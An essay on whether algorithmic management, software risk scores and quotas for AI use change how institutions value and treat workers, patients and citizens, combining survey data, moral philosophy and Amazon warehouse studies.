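# Whether working alongside AI changes how institutions view and treat people

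## What the question asks and what evidence could answer it

Employers, hospitals, insurers and public agencies now leave to software a good deal of the sorting and supervising that foremen, nurses and case officers used to do themselves. Some of this software runs on artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning models that learn patterns from data, and much of it is ordinary code. Critics argue that an institution which deals with people this way comes to see them differently, as so many units of output, cost or risk. Others reply that large organisations always saw people like that and have merely bought faster tools. (An institution, for this purpose, is an organisation with rules and offices that outlast the people in them.)

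In March 2025 a large medical-device company in China opened an internal AI assistant to its sales, research and office staff. In the first month only 14.8% of them sent it a query, so the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month. The penalty was a formal warning for a first miss and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated misses. Gong, Hou and colleagues had the text of every query for their paper *When Less Is More* (2026). Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries, and 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

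When someone books an outpatient appointment, a program linked to the hospital's records estimates the chance that they will miss it. The patient may never notice the software. If the chance looks high, the clinic can book a second patient into the same slot, in which case anyone who comes may wait longer, or it can phone the day before and offer a lift.

The citizen's case is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When somebody reports that a child is being neglected there, a county employee takes the call and decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, that employee has also seen a score from 1 to 20 that software calculates from public records about the family.

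### Three practices, and two things they might change

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software, in place of a human manager, to assign work and to monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. The software doesn't have to use AI, so a program that fills a shift roster by fixed rules counts.

*Automated triage* is the use of software to rank people by urgency, need or risk, and so decide who gets attention first, later or not at all. The clinic and the county both do this with a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person or household is to have some future outcome. A human may still make the final decision, as in Allegheny County.

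The third practice is newer and has no settled name. An institution applies an *AI yardstick* whenever it judges a person's work against AI's output or speed, or by how much the person uses AI. The medical-device company judged its staff by how much they used AI. A publisher would be judging by speed if it asked why a translator needs a week for what a chatbot drafts in a minute.

How an institution *views* people is different from how it *treats* them, though people who worry about these practices tend to conflate the two. Because institutions have no minds, a workable definition of their "view" has to be something we can check. We can define it as the categories and measures an institution keeps: which facts about a person it records, which of those it uses to rank people, and which facts it has no way to record. Treatment is what then happens to the person, which we can observe in pace,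 pay, waiting time, the reasons an official gives for a decision, and whether anyone will hear an appeal.

An institution can treat people differently without viewing them differently. The clinic's estimate expresses one view of the patient but is compatible with two quite different treatments, the double booking and the lift. At the medical-device company, branches reported after three months that staff found 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to produce, and headquarters halved the target. According to Gong and colleagues, it did so without first looking at usage figures or at what people had typed. Headquarters still judged employees by a crude monthly count, but it treated them more mildly in response to their complaints.

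A narrow view can do harm all the same. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions are hard to measure and therefore drop out of software evaluations, so that people who contribute mainly in those ways risk looking worse than they are. This is a conceptual argument, with no data behind it, and it would apply just as well to a factory that paid by the piece in 1900. (Whether so thin a view of a person also offends against their dignity is a philosophical question, and a separate one.)

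### How common the practices are

The figures vary enormously with who answers and what counts.

Managers report the highest rates of algorithmic management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Its policy brief on the same survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of managers in the United States worked at firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The brief attributes these high rates to a broad definition. A firm counted as an adopter if it had any of 15 kinds of tool, from software that logs working time to performance leaderboards and fatigue sensors. Tools for evaluating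 performance, which come closest to an institution's view of its workers, were much rarer in Europe, at 35%, though not in the United States.

The figures are lower when researchers survey workers. In late 2024 and early 2025, the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, surveyed 70,316 people by telephone across all 27 EU countries. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37% of EU workers and the comings and goings of 36%. Automated management is less common. Software allocates shifts or hours to 24% of workers and tasks to 21%, ranks 12% against their colleagues, and sets the speed of work for 5%. The survey's short summary, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management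 and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), reports that only 2% of workers are subject to every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. Workers like the warehouse picker whom a computer times from one item to the next therefore exist, but they are rare.

Some of these shares are lower still in newer results. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), published at the end of October by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, draws on interviews from 2024. It reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and determines working hours for 10%. The last figure is less than half the Joint Research Centre's 24%, and wording probably explains much of the gap. The Joint Research Centre's interviewers asked whether people's rosters were "automatically allocated to them via a digital device",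 and someone whose manager draws up the roster and sends it through an app might well say yes. Eurofound's interviewers asked about a computer program doing the task. They interviewed over 36,600 people face to face in 35 countries, and the percentages include anyone who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent", according to a note to *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026).

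Workers also may not know which tools their workplace has. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* reports that in a trade-union survey, mostly of people in computing and telecommunications, 34% could not tell whether their workplace had such tools. Managers know better what the firm has bought, but a firm that owns a tool may use it on only a few people. Workers' true exposure presumably lies between the results of manager and worker surveys, and nearer the workers' answers.

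The best counts for patients come from the United States. The federal health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. ASTP based the 2024 figure on 2,080 hospitals. Predictive AI means statistical or machine-learning models that classify individuals or give them a risk score, such as their risk of missing an appointment. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) reports that 92% of the hospitals that used predictive AI used it to forecast the course of inpatients' health. These figures don't measure how often a score changed what a nurse or doctor did.

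Health insurers also use AI widely. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises a survey of 93 companies in 16 US states by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, in which 84% said they used AI or machine learning. Among sellers of individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring it for prior authorisation, where an insurer decides in advance whether to approve a treatment. That figure may include companies that were only exploring it, and the NAIC's own summary uses the same combined wording. Welfare and child-protection offices adopt scoring agency by agency, so national percentages for them are harder to find.

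Surveys relevant to the AI yardstick measure AI use. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 32% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a week. That figure doesn't show how many of them have a boss who judges them by this yardstick, but Gong and colleagues observe that firms increasingly track AI use and include it in performance reviews.

### What institutions did before AI

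A claim that software changed something needs a "before", and the before was not gentle.

In the 1880s the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing steelworkers with a stopwatch. He broke each job into motions and worked out how long a good worker should take over each motion. His best-known story is about men who loaded iron into railway wagons at Bethlehem Steel. By his account, parts of which historians doubt, their daily load rose from about 12½ tons to 47½, for about 60% more pay. *The Principles of Scientific Management*, published in 1911, said that "in the future the system must be first". Taylor's clerks used pencil and paper for several functions on the OECD's list of 15 tools, including task instructions, work speed and worker targets.

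In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as running on files and general rules and handling each case without regard for the person. He called this dehumanising but meant it partly as praise, since an official who ignores who people are also ignores their family connections. This is relevant to the complaint that software treats everyone as a number, because for many people without connections, being treated that way was an improvement.

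Numerical targets in public services are the most recent part of the baseline, and perhaps the closest to today's systems. In the 2000s English hospitals had to deal with almost all emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some left people waiting in ambulances outside because the four hours began only when patients entered the building. In Chicago, where schools were held accountable for their test results, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found teachers altering pupils' answer sheets. The management scholar Steven Kerr had described the general pattern in 1975, in which organisations reward what they can measure and hope for something else. The employees who kept sending an AI assistant the same question until the counter reached 200 fit this pattern.

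Researchers who think the present shift is large accept that it continues older practices. Fernández-Macías, Wright and Villani, who worked on the Joint Research Centre's survey, write in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025) that early forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management go back decades, to the first wave of digitalisation. So if AI has changed how institutions value people, the change should be visible when compared with those earlier practices. Software can time every worker all year, while a person with a stopwatch could time one worker for an afternoon. The evidence has to establish whether that difference of degree amounts to a different way of valuing people.

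### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose a call-centre agent tells an interviewer, "I am treated like a robot." The agent knows best how the job feels. The remark is weaker evidence of how the centre treats its staff, because agents in another centre may have the same targets and breaks and not mind them. It is almost no evidence of what caused the treatment. Supervisors may have scripted and timed calls for years before the company bought any software. The company may have lost a contract and cut a fifth of the staff in the month the software arrived. Or the software may have caused the change by letting supervisors time every call instead of one in fifty. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need data from the same centre before the purchase, or from a similar centre that never bought the software.

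Large surveys have the same problem. Eurofound finds more job strain, meaning demands that exceed the resources to meet them, among employees under algorithmic management. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), working with the Joint Research Centre's data, find less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress. This is especially so where software directs how and how fast people carry out tasks, and more so where several such practices are combined. One would expect this pattern if software did the damage, but also if strict employers buy more software. The raw correlations are tiny (about −0.04 between either main type of algorithmic management and autonomy, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation), and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues state that their analysis cannot establish causes.

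Ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods observing and questioning people, is the best way to learn *how* a system affects them. An ethnographer can see what a supervisor does when a worker disputes a score, or notice that practice differs from the official rule. But ethnographies cover few sites, and those sites already use the software. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) raise this problem for workplace case studies in general, and add that workers who fear for their jobs may overstate how content they are. Ethnographies also usually lack a comparison group.

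In a vignette experiment, participants judge a described case whose details the researcher varies at random, so a difference in answers must come from the difference in the description. The method suits questions about judgement, such as whether managers rate an employee lower when a machine's output is shown next to the employee's, but it is poorly suited to questions about experience. Dong and colleagues point out that people predict their own feelings poorly, and those who have never had an AI manager may be drawing on news stories about Amazon warehouses. In a survey of 488 people in the UK, two-thirds disapproved of replacing human managers with AI ones.

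Dong and colleagues tested how people react in practice to being judged by an algorithm. They ran a field experiment, which assigns people at random to different conditions in a real setting. They hired 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to fill in a long personality test. Each worker knew that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. The next day 363 workers came back for the verdict, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for about half of them. Workers who had been careful but lost the bonus felt unfairly treated, to much the same degree whether an algorithm or a researcher had judged them. Effort and motivation did not differ noticeably either.

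This is good causal evidence on a narrow question. Both judges applied identical criteria, so only who or what delivered the verdict varied. The experiment did not test how often an employer measures people or how fast they must work, which algorithmic management may change most. Participants also did only fifteen minutes of anonymous piecework, which is quite different from a career.

Administrative data, the records that institutions routinely keep, cover real stakes over long periods, such as pay, waiting times, sales, benefits stopped and children taken into care. Sometimes they can also reveal causes, if an institution changes a rule in some places before others. This happened at the medical-device company after headquarters announced the lower target in an informal memo. Nineteen branches applied it in July 2025 and others later, while 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong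 and colleagues compared branches month by month and estimate that the lower target cut queries by 30%, that about nine-tenths of the lost queries were repeats or off-task, and that monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

However, the comparison is between a strict AI yardstick and a milder one. The original order reached every branch at the same time, leaving no unaffected group to compare with, and the researchers treat its effects as only descriptive. Query logs and sales figures also don't record whether anyone found the order insulting, which somebody would have had to ask people directly.

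## What it means to treat a person as a thing or a number

An employee who complains that she is "just a number" might mean that the company is only using her, that her manager seems to have forgotten she has feelings, or that her annual review came back as a score of 3.4. Each complaint corresponds to a different idea in philosophy or social science, and a workplace can do one of these things without doing the others.

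### Using people

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". He uses "humanity" to mean, roughly, the capacity to set goals and work towards them. An end is something that matters for its own sake.

Kant's rule is against treating people *merely* as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that people use each other all the time and often do no wrong by it. A hospital uses its nurses to care for patients, and the nurses use the hospital to pay their rent. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. The lender can't share the borrower's purpose because he doesn't know what it is. An employer who told drivers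 that a camera was there for their safety, and then used the footage to dismiss the slow ones, would be doing much the same.

Philosophers still argue about when using a person counts as "merely" using them. Some say I merely use you if I would go ahead whether or not you agreed. Others say I do so only if I breach a duty I owe you, and they point to cases where consent can't be the test. Paramedics don't wait for an unconscious patient to agree, and an official may investigate a parent against the parent's wishes. On this second view, a child-protection score isn't wrong just because the family never consented to it.

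Kant also separates price from dignity. Whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever has dignity has no equivalent. He says that skill and hard work have a market price, so paying people for what they do, even by the minute, doesn't break his rule. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the price of someone's labour as the worth of the person.

A person's *instrumental value* is their worth to an institution because of what they produce or cost. Their *standing* is their claim that the institution hear them, give them reasons and treat them decently, whatever they produce. If a packer hurts her back and fills half as many boxes, her instrumental value to the company drops by about half, but her standing shouldn't change. The company still owes her an explanation if it moves her to another job, and a hearing if she thinks the move is a mistake.

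Whether an institution values people for themselves or only for their usefulness becomes clear when someone stops being useful or becomes expensive. Until then, good treatment can come from either motive, since a company may run a decent canteen only because hungry staff work badly.

Standing is a more modest idea than Kant's dignity. Kant rests dignity on the capacity to reason and to give oneself moral laws, which is awkward in a hospital, where some of the patients are newborn and others have advanced dementia. Standing requires only that the claim not rise and fall with output or cost. (It is close to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977. We owe that to everyone equally, whereas people earn "appraisal respect" by being good at something.)

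### Seven features of objectification

In *Objectification* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing, and using someone is only one of them. Her examples are mostly passages about sex from novels, so the right-hand column gives examples from work and medicine.

| Feature | What the objectifier does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Treats the person as a tool for the objectifier's purposes | A company sets the length of breaks purely by what keeps output highest |
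| Denial of autonomy | Treats the person as unable to decide for themselves | A scheduling app assigns shifts and offers no way to decline one |
| Inertness | Treats the person as lacking agency, perhaps activity too | Doctors discuss a conscious patient's options with each other across the bed |
| Fungibility | Treats the person as interchangeable with other people, or with things | A manager replaces half a team overnight and expects nothing to change |
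| Violability | Treats the person as something it is permissible to break into | A clinician begins an intimate examination without asking |
| Ownership | Treats the person as something one can buy or sell | A firm hires out an employee to another firm for a fee, and the employee has no say |
| Denial of subjectivity | Treats the person's feelings and experience as something to ignore | A clinic dismisses any pain that a scan can't explain |

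Nussbaum doesn't say how many of these features are needed for objectification. She calls it a loose cluster of ideas, and thinks people sometimes use the word for one feature alone, but more often for several together. No single feature on her list implies all the others. For example, a call centre that tracks its agents' moods because miserable agents sell less treats them as instruments while taking a strong interest in how they feel.

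She applies the list to Karl Marx's account of factory workers, without asking whether the account is true. Marx's workers lack autonomy, and their employers use them and care little about what they experience. The workers are also thoroughly fungible, with one another and at times with machines. But their employers don't treat them as inert, because the workers' activity is what they pay for. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (Bender, 2024) gives a present-day case of fungibility. On platforms for small online tasks, customers deal with ID numbers, which encourages them to treat the people behind the numbers as interchangeable pieces of software. A publisher who asks why a translator can't match a chatbot's speed goes further and treats the translator as interchangeable with the machine, at least in asking that question.

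Nussbaum thinks some objectification is harmless. She gives the example of using her lover's stomach as a pillow, which she considers fine if he doesn't mind, it doesn't hurt, and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. Whether objectification is harmful depends on the whole relationship, and the same is true in institutions. Knowing that a company puts timers on workbenches isn't enough to judge whether it objectifies its staff. We would also have to know what else happens there, such as what a supervisor does when somebody is slow because her child is ill.

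### Seeing people as animals or as machines

Psychologists who write about dehumanization usually focus on what one person fails to see in another. In *Dehumanization* (2006), Nick Haslam argues that this failure takes two forms because people have two ideas of what being human involves.

Haslam distinguishes two kinds of dehumanization. *Animalistic* dehumanization means denying people the traits that separate humans from other animals, such as self-control, refinement, moral sense and higher thought. Those who do this see others as coarse and driven by appetite, and tend to feel disgust and contempt for them. The clearest examples come from ethnic hatred. *Mechanistic* dehumanization means denying people what is deep and typical in humans, including emotion, warmth, curiosity, individuality and a will of one's own. Those who do this see others as cold, passive and interchangeable, like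 objects or automata, and tend to feel indifferent to them.

In three studies by Haslam and his colleagues, participants rated how far personality traits were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature. Across traits, the two sets of ratings either didn't correlate or correlated negatively, which supports treating the two ideas as separate. In another study, which measured quick mental associations, people linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. Businesspeople aren't generally despised, so one can see people as machine-like without looking down on them. Students also attributed more human nature to themselves than to the average student, which suggests that seeing others as slightly less human is ordinary.

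The mechanistic form of dehumanization is the relevant one for software in institutions, and Haslam names medicine and technology as its typical settings. Critics of modern medicine complain that care is standardised, with little warmth, and that instrument readings displace the patient's own account. But some doctors may also need the distance. Haslam cites work that presents dehumanization as a way to cope with the distress of treating dying patients.

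Only people can dehumanize in Haslam's sense, because an institution doesn't perceive anyone. Evidence about it therefore has to come from managers, nurses and officials, or from participants in psychology experiments. Bender uses the word more broadly, for a failure to perceive someone as fully human, acts that express that failure, or the experience of being dehumanized. Some philosophers take what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "harms-based approach" and count any treatment as dehumanizing if it damages or lessens a person's humanity. On that definition, an insurer's software could dehumanize a patient even if nobody at the insurer had a dehumanizing thought.

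Cruelty often depends on seeing that the victim is human. Tarasenko-Struc (2021) discusses the philosopher Kate Manne's observation that one violent misogynist's resentment of women depended on his assuming that they had preferences, agency and a capacity for love. A spiteful supervisor likewise knows what will humiliate somebody. A study finding that managers see their staff as machine-like therefore doesn't by itself show that the managers treat them worse.

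### Turning people into one number

The 3.4 on the annual review is a different case, an example of commensuration. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines the term as comparing different things by a common metric. In practice this usually means turning unlike qualities into a single number.

Suppose a call centre scores its agents by doubling the number of calls they take per hour and adding ten times their average customer rating, which runs from 1 to 5. Ana takes 10 calls an hour and averages 4.5, so her score is 20 + 45 = 65. Ben takes 15 calls and averages 3.5, so his is 30 + 35 = 65. Whoever chose the weights decided that one rating point is worth five calls an hour, probably without thinking of it that way. Had they multiplied the rating by 20 instead, Ana would have beaten Ben by 110 to 100. Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a form of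 power, which in this case belongs to whoever sets the weights.

Anything outside the formula has no effect on Ana's score. If she spends half an hour with a customer whose husband has just died, the score reflects only fewer calls and perhaps one good rating.

This looks a lot like Kant's idea of price, since Ana's 65 points are as good as Ben's. But Kant allows labour to have a price, and comparing two people's work by a crude formula may be unfair without denying anybody's dignity. The problem is different when the score determines things that shouldn't depend on output, such as whether a manager will listen to Ana's complaint.

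### From measuring people to valuing them less

Critics of management and welfare software often move quickly from "it measures people" to "it devalues them". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions act on what they record.
2. Software records people as quantities.
3. Whatever an institution doesn't record loses weight in its decisions.
4. So institutions that rely on software come to value people less as persons.

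People inside institutions act on a great deal that nobody writes down, so it isn't quite true that institutions act on what they record. A nurse moves a patient nearer the desk because he looks grey. Even the medical-device company that counted its employees' AI queries halved the target because branches complained, and headquarters didn't look at the counts first. But a regional director, or a program that reads from a database, can't see the patient as the nurse can. The premise is therefore most accurate where the person or software making the decision is far from the individual it concerns.

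The claim that software records people as quantities is weaker than it was a few years ago. Language models can read a letter of complaint, and an ambient AI scribe can listen to a clinical visit and draft the medical note in full sentences. Such a record could hold more of a patient's own story than a rushed doctor's notes. But a hospital with forty beds and sixty patients still has to rank them, which again places them all on a single scale, so language models may change what goes into a score without removing the need for one.

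Paper files also reduced people to categories, but *Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?* (García-Ruiz and Rocchi, 2025) argues that algorithmic management differs in kind, and is not a new Taylorism or an automated bureaucracy, because it creates new structures of power and guides workers through an odd combination of autonomy and dependence. It describes Uber drivers accepting jobs through an app without knowing the passenger's destination before the pickup. This is a real difference in how the company controls drivers, but it is less clear that the company values them differently, since drivers were presumably a source of revenue to the old taxi firm too.

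The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed formally in 1991 that if two tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only one, paying more for that one draws effort away from the other. Konjen argues that mentoring suffers in an office that rewards only what its software can count, and this result would explain why. But there is no reason to expect the same effect if nobody's pay or job depends on the measurement, or if the unmeasured work takes no time away from the measured work.

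Recording something can also give it weight it didn't have before. When hospitals started asking patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, they put a private feeling into the file, where a doctor who ignored it might have to explain why. People would much rather keep some facts out of the record, such as their union sympathies. In *What's New with Numbers?*, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) ask what each kind of quantification makes people notice and what they still don't notice. That seems a better starting point than assuming that whatever goes unmeasured must suffer.

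Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. They show at most that an institution will attend more closely to people's instrumental value, which it could do without taking their standing less seriously. A company could know every packer's output to the second and still give each of them a proper hearing. Mennicken and Espeland describe a software developer, Mark Koester, who published his own year in numbers, including 2,137 completed tasks and 2,941 km of running. He may well have come to see himself differently, but he chose the measures and could stop, so it would be strange to say that he had lost respect for himself.

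So the argument needs another premise, roughly that people who get used to treating others as sources of output stop asking about anything else. Nussbaum makes a version of this claim in her discussion of slavery, where she writes that once someone treats a person as a mere tool, it becomes very easy to stop asking what that person is likely to feel or want. That is plausible of slave owners, who had denied their slaves' autonomy from the outset. But an employee can resign, and a patient can usually refuse treatment, so institutions may not stop asking what they feel or want, or may do so less.

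If this argument is right, institutions should hold fewer hearings and give less detailed reasons for their decisions after the software arrives, and slow or expensive people should fare worse than they used to. More precise measurement wouldn't by itself be evidence for the argument. Mennicken and Espeland caution against any single account of what quantification does, and its effects may well differ between a warehouse and a clinic.

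### When an impersonal rule is the more respectful one

A cyclist falls off his bike, says he is fine and wants to go home. A nurse takes his blood pressure, which is 80 over 50, and the doctors find that he is bleeding internally. They trusted an instrument over his own account of how he felt, which is more or less what the critics of medicine in Haslam's review object to. But this was not objectification, because the doctors used the number for his sake and still had to explain the operation to him and ask for his consent. It would be more troubling if an insurer used the same reading to raise his premium without telling him.

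In other cases, people should want impersonal treatment. A public housing list, for example, might rank applicants by date of application and family size. The clerk doesn't know the applicants and isn't supposed to care who they are. For a man with no friends at the town hall, this may be better treatment than he gets elsewhere. He doesn't have to be charming or grateful, or describe his divorce to a stranger who will decide whether he deserves sympathy. If somebody jumps ahead of him, he can point to the rule.

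In Nussbaum's terms, the applicants are fungible. But she singles out fungibility as clearly compatible with respecting people's autonomy, provided they are interchangeable with other autonomous people, and she notes that some writers connect it with democratic equality. Kant offers support too. He describes an ideal community that we arrive at by leaving aside its members' personal differences, and he distrusts feeling as a guide because feelings vary endlessly in degree and can't supply an equal standard. Kant was writing about the foundations of morality, but his point also applies to housing offices. An official who goes by sympathy will feel more of it for some people than for others, and probably most for people like himself.

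A supervisor with favourites makes the same point from the other side. She knows the names of everyone's children, notices when someone is upset, and gives the best shifts to the people she likes. Nobody on her team could accuse her of treating them as machines. Those she doesn't like, however, have nothing to appeal to, and even the favourites keep their shifts only as long as they keep her affection. A program that shared out shifts by a published rule would probably make the place feel colder. It would also give some of the staff a standing that they had never had. (This is one reason why a survey that asks workers whether their boss is kind can't tell us whether they have any standing.)

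This defence of impersonal rules is limited, because a rule treats people equally only in the respects it mentions. A family whose child uses a wheelchair may reach the top of the housing list and get a flat up three flights of stairs, unless the rule covers disability or the clerk has *discretion*, meaning room to depart from a rule or score in a particular case. But discretion also makes favouritism possible again. An institution can reduce this risk by asking for written reasons for each exception, but some risk will remain.

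Bender rejects the hope that machines could make decisions fairer. She argues that supposedly impartial systems encode the values of whoever holds power, and that they can't work around a rule when the facts call for it, as experienced people can. She also sees handing hard decisions to such systems as a way of shirking accountability. Her point about flexibility is somewhat weaker now, since recent language models can take unusual circumstances into account if somebody describes them, and it was always as much about rigid rules as about computers. Her point about accountability stands, because however much the software improves, a person still has to answer for the result, and the software can't provide one.

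Kant's own version of impersonal law also requires that everyone who lives under the laws be able to see themselves as their author. A secret score doesn't meet this condition, but a housing rule that anyone can read and that voters can get changed comes reasonably close.

The remaining case is an algorithm that is fair but that nobody can question. Suppose the program that replaced the supervisor shares out the bad shifts evenly over the year, but workers who ask why they got this Sunday get no explanation from the program or the company. García-Ruiz and Rocchi describe something similar on online platforms, though without assuming fairness. Workers who complain often get only preset answers, the reasons for sanctions are cryptic, and appeals seldom succeed.

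Even if the outcomes are fair, the worker with the Sunday shift can have grounds to appeal, because she doesn't know what the program's decision was based on. She is a little like Kant's lender, who couldn't agree to the purpose of the deal because he didn't know what it was. People accept the result of a lottery without being given reasons, but they know how a lottery works and can see that it ignores everything about them. We also stipulated that the program was fair, and in a real workplace nobody could be confident of that without being able to question it.

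A right of appeal may not be enough to fix this. García-Ruiz and Rocchi note that platform workers who win their appeals don't get back to where they were, because others have taken their place in the meantime. Where workers are that easy to replace, the company would have to hear the appeal before it acts.

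## Warehouse work under software management

Large online retailers measure their warehouse staff more closely than most employers measure any of their staff. Researchers have studied Amazon far more than its competitors, mostly by talking to the people who put goods on shelves (stowers), take them off (pickers) and box them (packers).

### From a scan to a warning

Nearly everything in an Amazon warehouse has a barcode, including the goods, the shelves and the workers' badges. A picker scans her badge to log in at the start of her shift. A screen then shows her what to fetch and where it is. After she scans the location and the item, the next item appears on the screen. Every scan records who handled what, where and when.

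Software calculates two figures from these records. The *rate* is the number of items a worker handles per hour. *Time off task* is time when a worker should be scanning but isn't, and it starts to count once a gap between scans has lasted a few minutes. People whose jobs don't involve scanning, such as those who clear away empty crates, have no rate, and somebody enters their hours by hand.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) collects American workers' accounts of the thresholds. Workers' estimates of the gap that triggers time off task ranged from two to five minutes, and one worker said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. On online forums, workers said the standard rate for newly hired pickers was over 200 items an hour and the rate in the busiest season was 420.

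Amazon describes the system differently. *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024* (Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues, 2024) includes the company's statement that it has no fixed quotas and bases its expectations on the pace employees set naturally. Amazon has told Parliament that a target at its British sites combines the individual's rate with the site's average over the previous four weeks. It also says that it doesn't use idle time, which it also calls time off task, as a performance target in itself, though managers may look at it when somebody is slow.

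Managers follow all this on laptops, using the Associate Development and Performance Tracker, or ADAPT. If a worker falls well behind the others or logs a long gap, a manager comes over and asks why. The manager can accept the explanation and clear the record, offer coaching, or enter a negative mark. British workers said that three negative marks bring a formal warning, and an Amazon executive acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that the company can dismiss people after three productivity flags. Alessandro Delfanti's *The Warehouse* (2021), an ethnography of an Amazon site in Piacenza, Italy, describes much the same arrangement as in Britain and America.

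### One shift, with numbers

Suppose a picker works at a station where robots bring the shelves to her. Her shift lasts ten hours, including two half-hour breaks, as is usual at Amazon's British sites. Her target is 180 items an hour, the minimum that one British worker reported for a robotic site. In nine working hours she would have to pick 1,620 items, or one every 20 seconds.

She keeps exactly that pace whenever she is picking. But a conveyor jams for 12 minutes, she goes to the toilet twice, for 9 minutes and then 7, and she scans her first item 4 minutes late after each of her two breaks. If the threshold is three minutes, all five gaps count as time off task, for a total of 36 minutes. In the remaining 504 minutes she picks 1,512 items, or 168 an hour over the nine hours. To reach 1,620 despite the gaps, she would have had to pick an item every 18.7 seconds during those 504 minutes.

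A manager asks her about the 36 minutes. He knows about the jam, so he takes those 12 minutes out of her record, which raises her rate to about 172. He could also excuse the toilet trips. If he doesn't, and most of her colleagues were faster, she may get a negative mark. The scans don't show whether she was ill or whether she spent the morning handling chocolate bars or popcorn machines.

A picker's target can also rise because her colleagues work faster. Several of the British workers said that colleagues on fixed-term contracts, who hoped to become permanent, worked so fast that they raised the expected pace for everyone. If 30 out of 100 pickers speed up from 180 items an hour to 210, the average rises from 180 to 189, and anyone still picking 180 is now about 5% below average. At an Amazon warehouse in Poland, a picker told interviewers that he had often yelled at a fast colleague to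 slow down. Taylor complained of similar behaviour among the labourers he timed, who held back because they expected their employer to respond to a fast day by demanding more work or paying less per piece.

### Tricks, and managers who can waive the numbers

Amazon restricts access to its warehouses, so Cheon did the fieldwork for her study with Erickson without entering one. For two years from September 2020, she followed three online communities of Amazon workers and interviewed 16 of their members, each at a different site, across 12 US states. Thirteen were in their twenties and none was a manager. Many others refused to talk, some because they suspected she worked for Amazon. People who discuss their job on a forum in their free time may be unusually unhappy with it, or unusually interested in how it works.

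The workers knew how the software worked. One stower with ten copies of the same book would scan a book and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten away at once, so he seemed to be stowing very fast. A picker printed out the barcodes of items and locations and scanned them from one spot. Others who were given a route with items far apart logged out for five minutes, until the software reassigned it to someone else. Two friends at neighbouring stations covered for each other. When one took a break, the other walked over after two or three minutes and stowed one item under the absent friend's name.

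Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described in 1979, after working in an American machine shop. The machinists competed to beat their quotas, which made the day pass faster and gave them a sense of control, but also got their employer more output. The comparison fits the stower with the ten books but is weaker for the two friends, since Amazon gains nothing from a longer break. The tricks show that workers keep some autonomy and ingenuity under the system, though their managers see only the resulting speed.

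Managers can override the numbers, so workers' relationships with them matter a great deal. One worker's record wrongly showed her on break for an hour. She avoided trouble because she had "a decent relationship with management", and she thought others might not have been able to. Several interviewees believed that managers edited records to improve their own figures. Workers in Britain also complained to Ustek Spilda and colleagues about favouritism, saying that connections affected who got the easier tasks and who could train for another department.

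Amazon's system flags more gaps in activity than any manager would want to punish, so managers have to choose which ones count. That choice can be affected by a supervisor's dislikes. A program that applied one published rule to everybody might have protected workers from this, but if managers had no discretion, a picker whose conveyor jammed would have nobody to explain the gap to.

### Why some workers prefer the system

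The largest set of interviews comes from Amazon's oldest Polish warehouse, near Poznań. *Coercion and Consent under Techno-Economic Despotism* (Miszczyński and Zanoni, 2025) draws on interviews with 78 people who worked there in 2019. Most were women, and nearly three-quarters worked for agencies rather than Amazon.

Amazon warehouse workers resented much about their jobs. One stower said that to Amazon she was "just a record in an Excel spreadsheet". Others compared themselves to zombies, and workers called the back pain, limb injuries and lost sleep that came with the job "Amazonian diseases".

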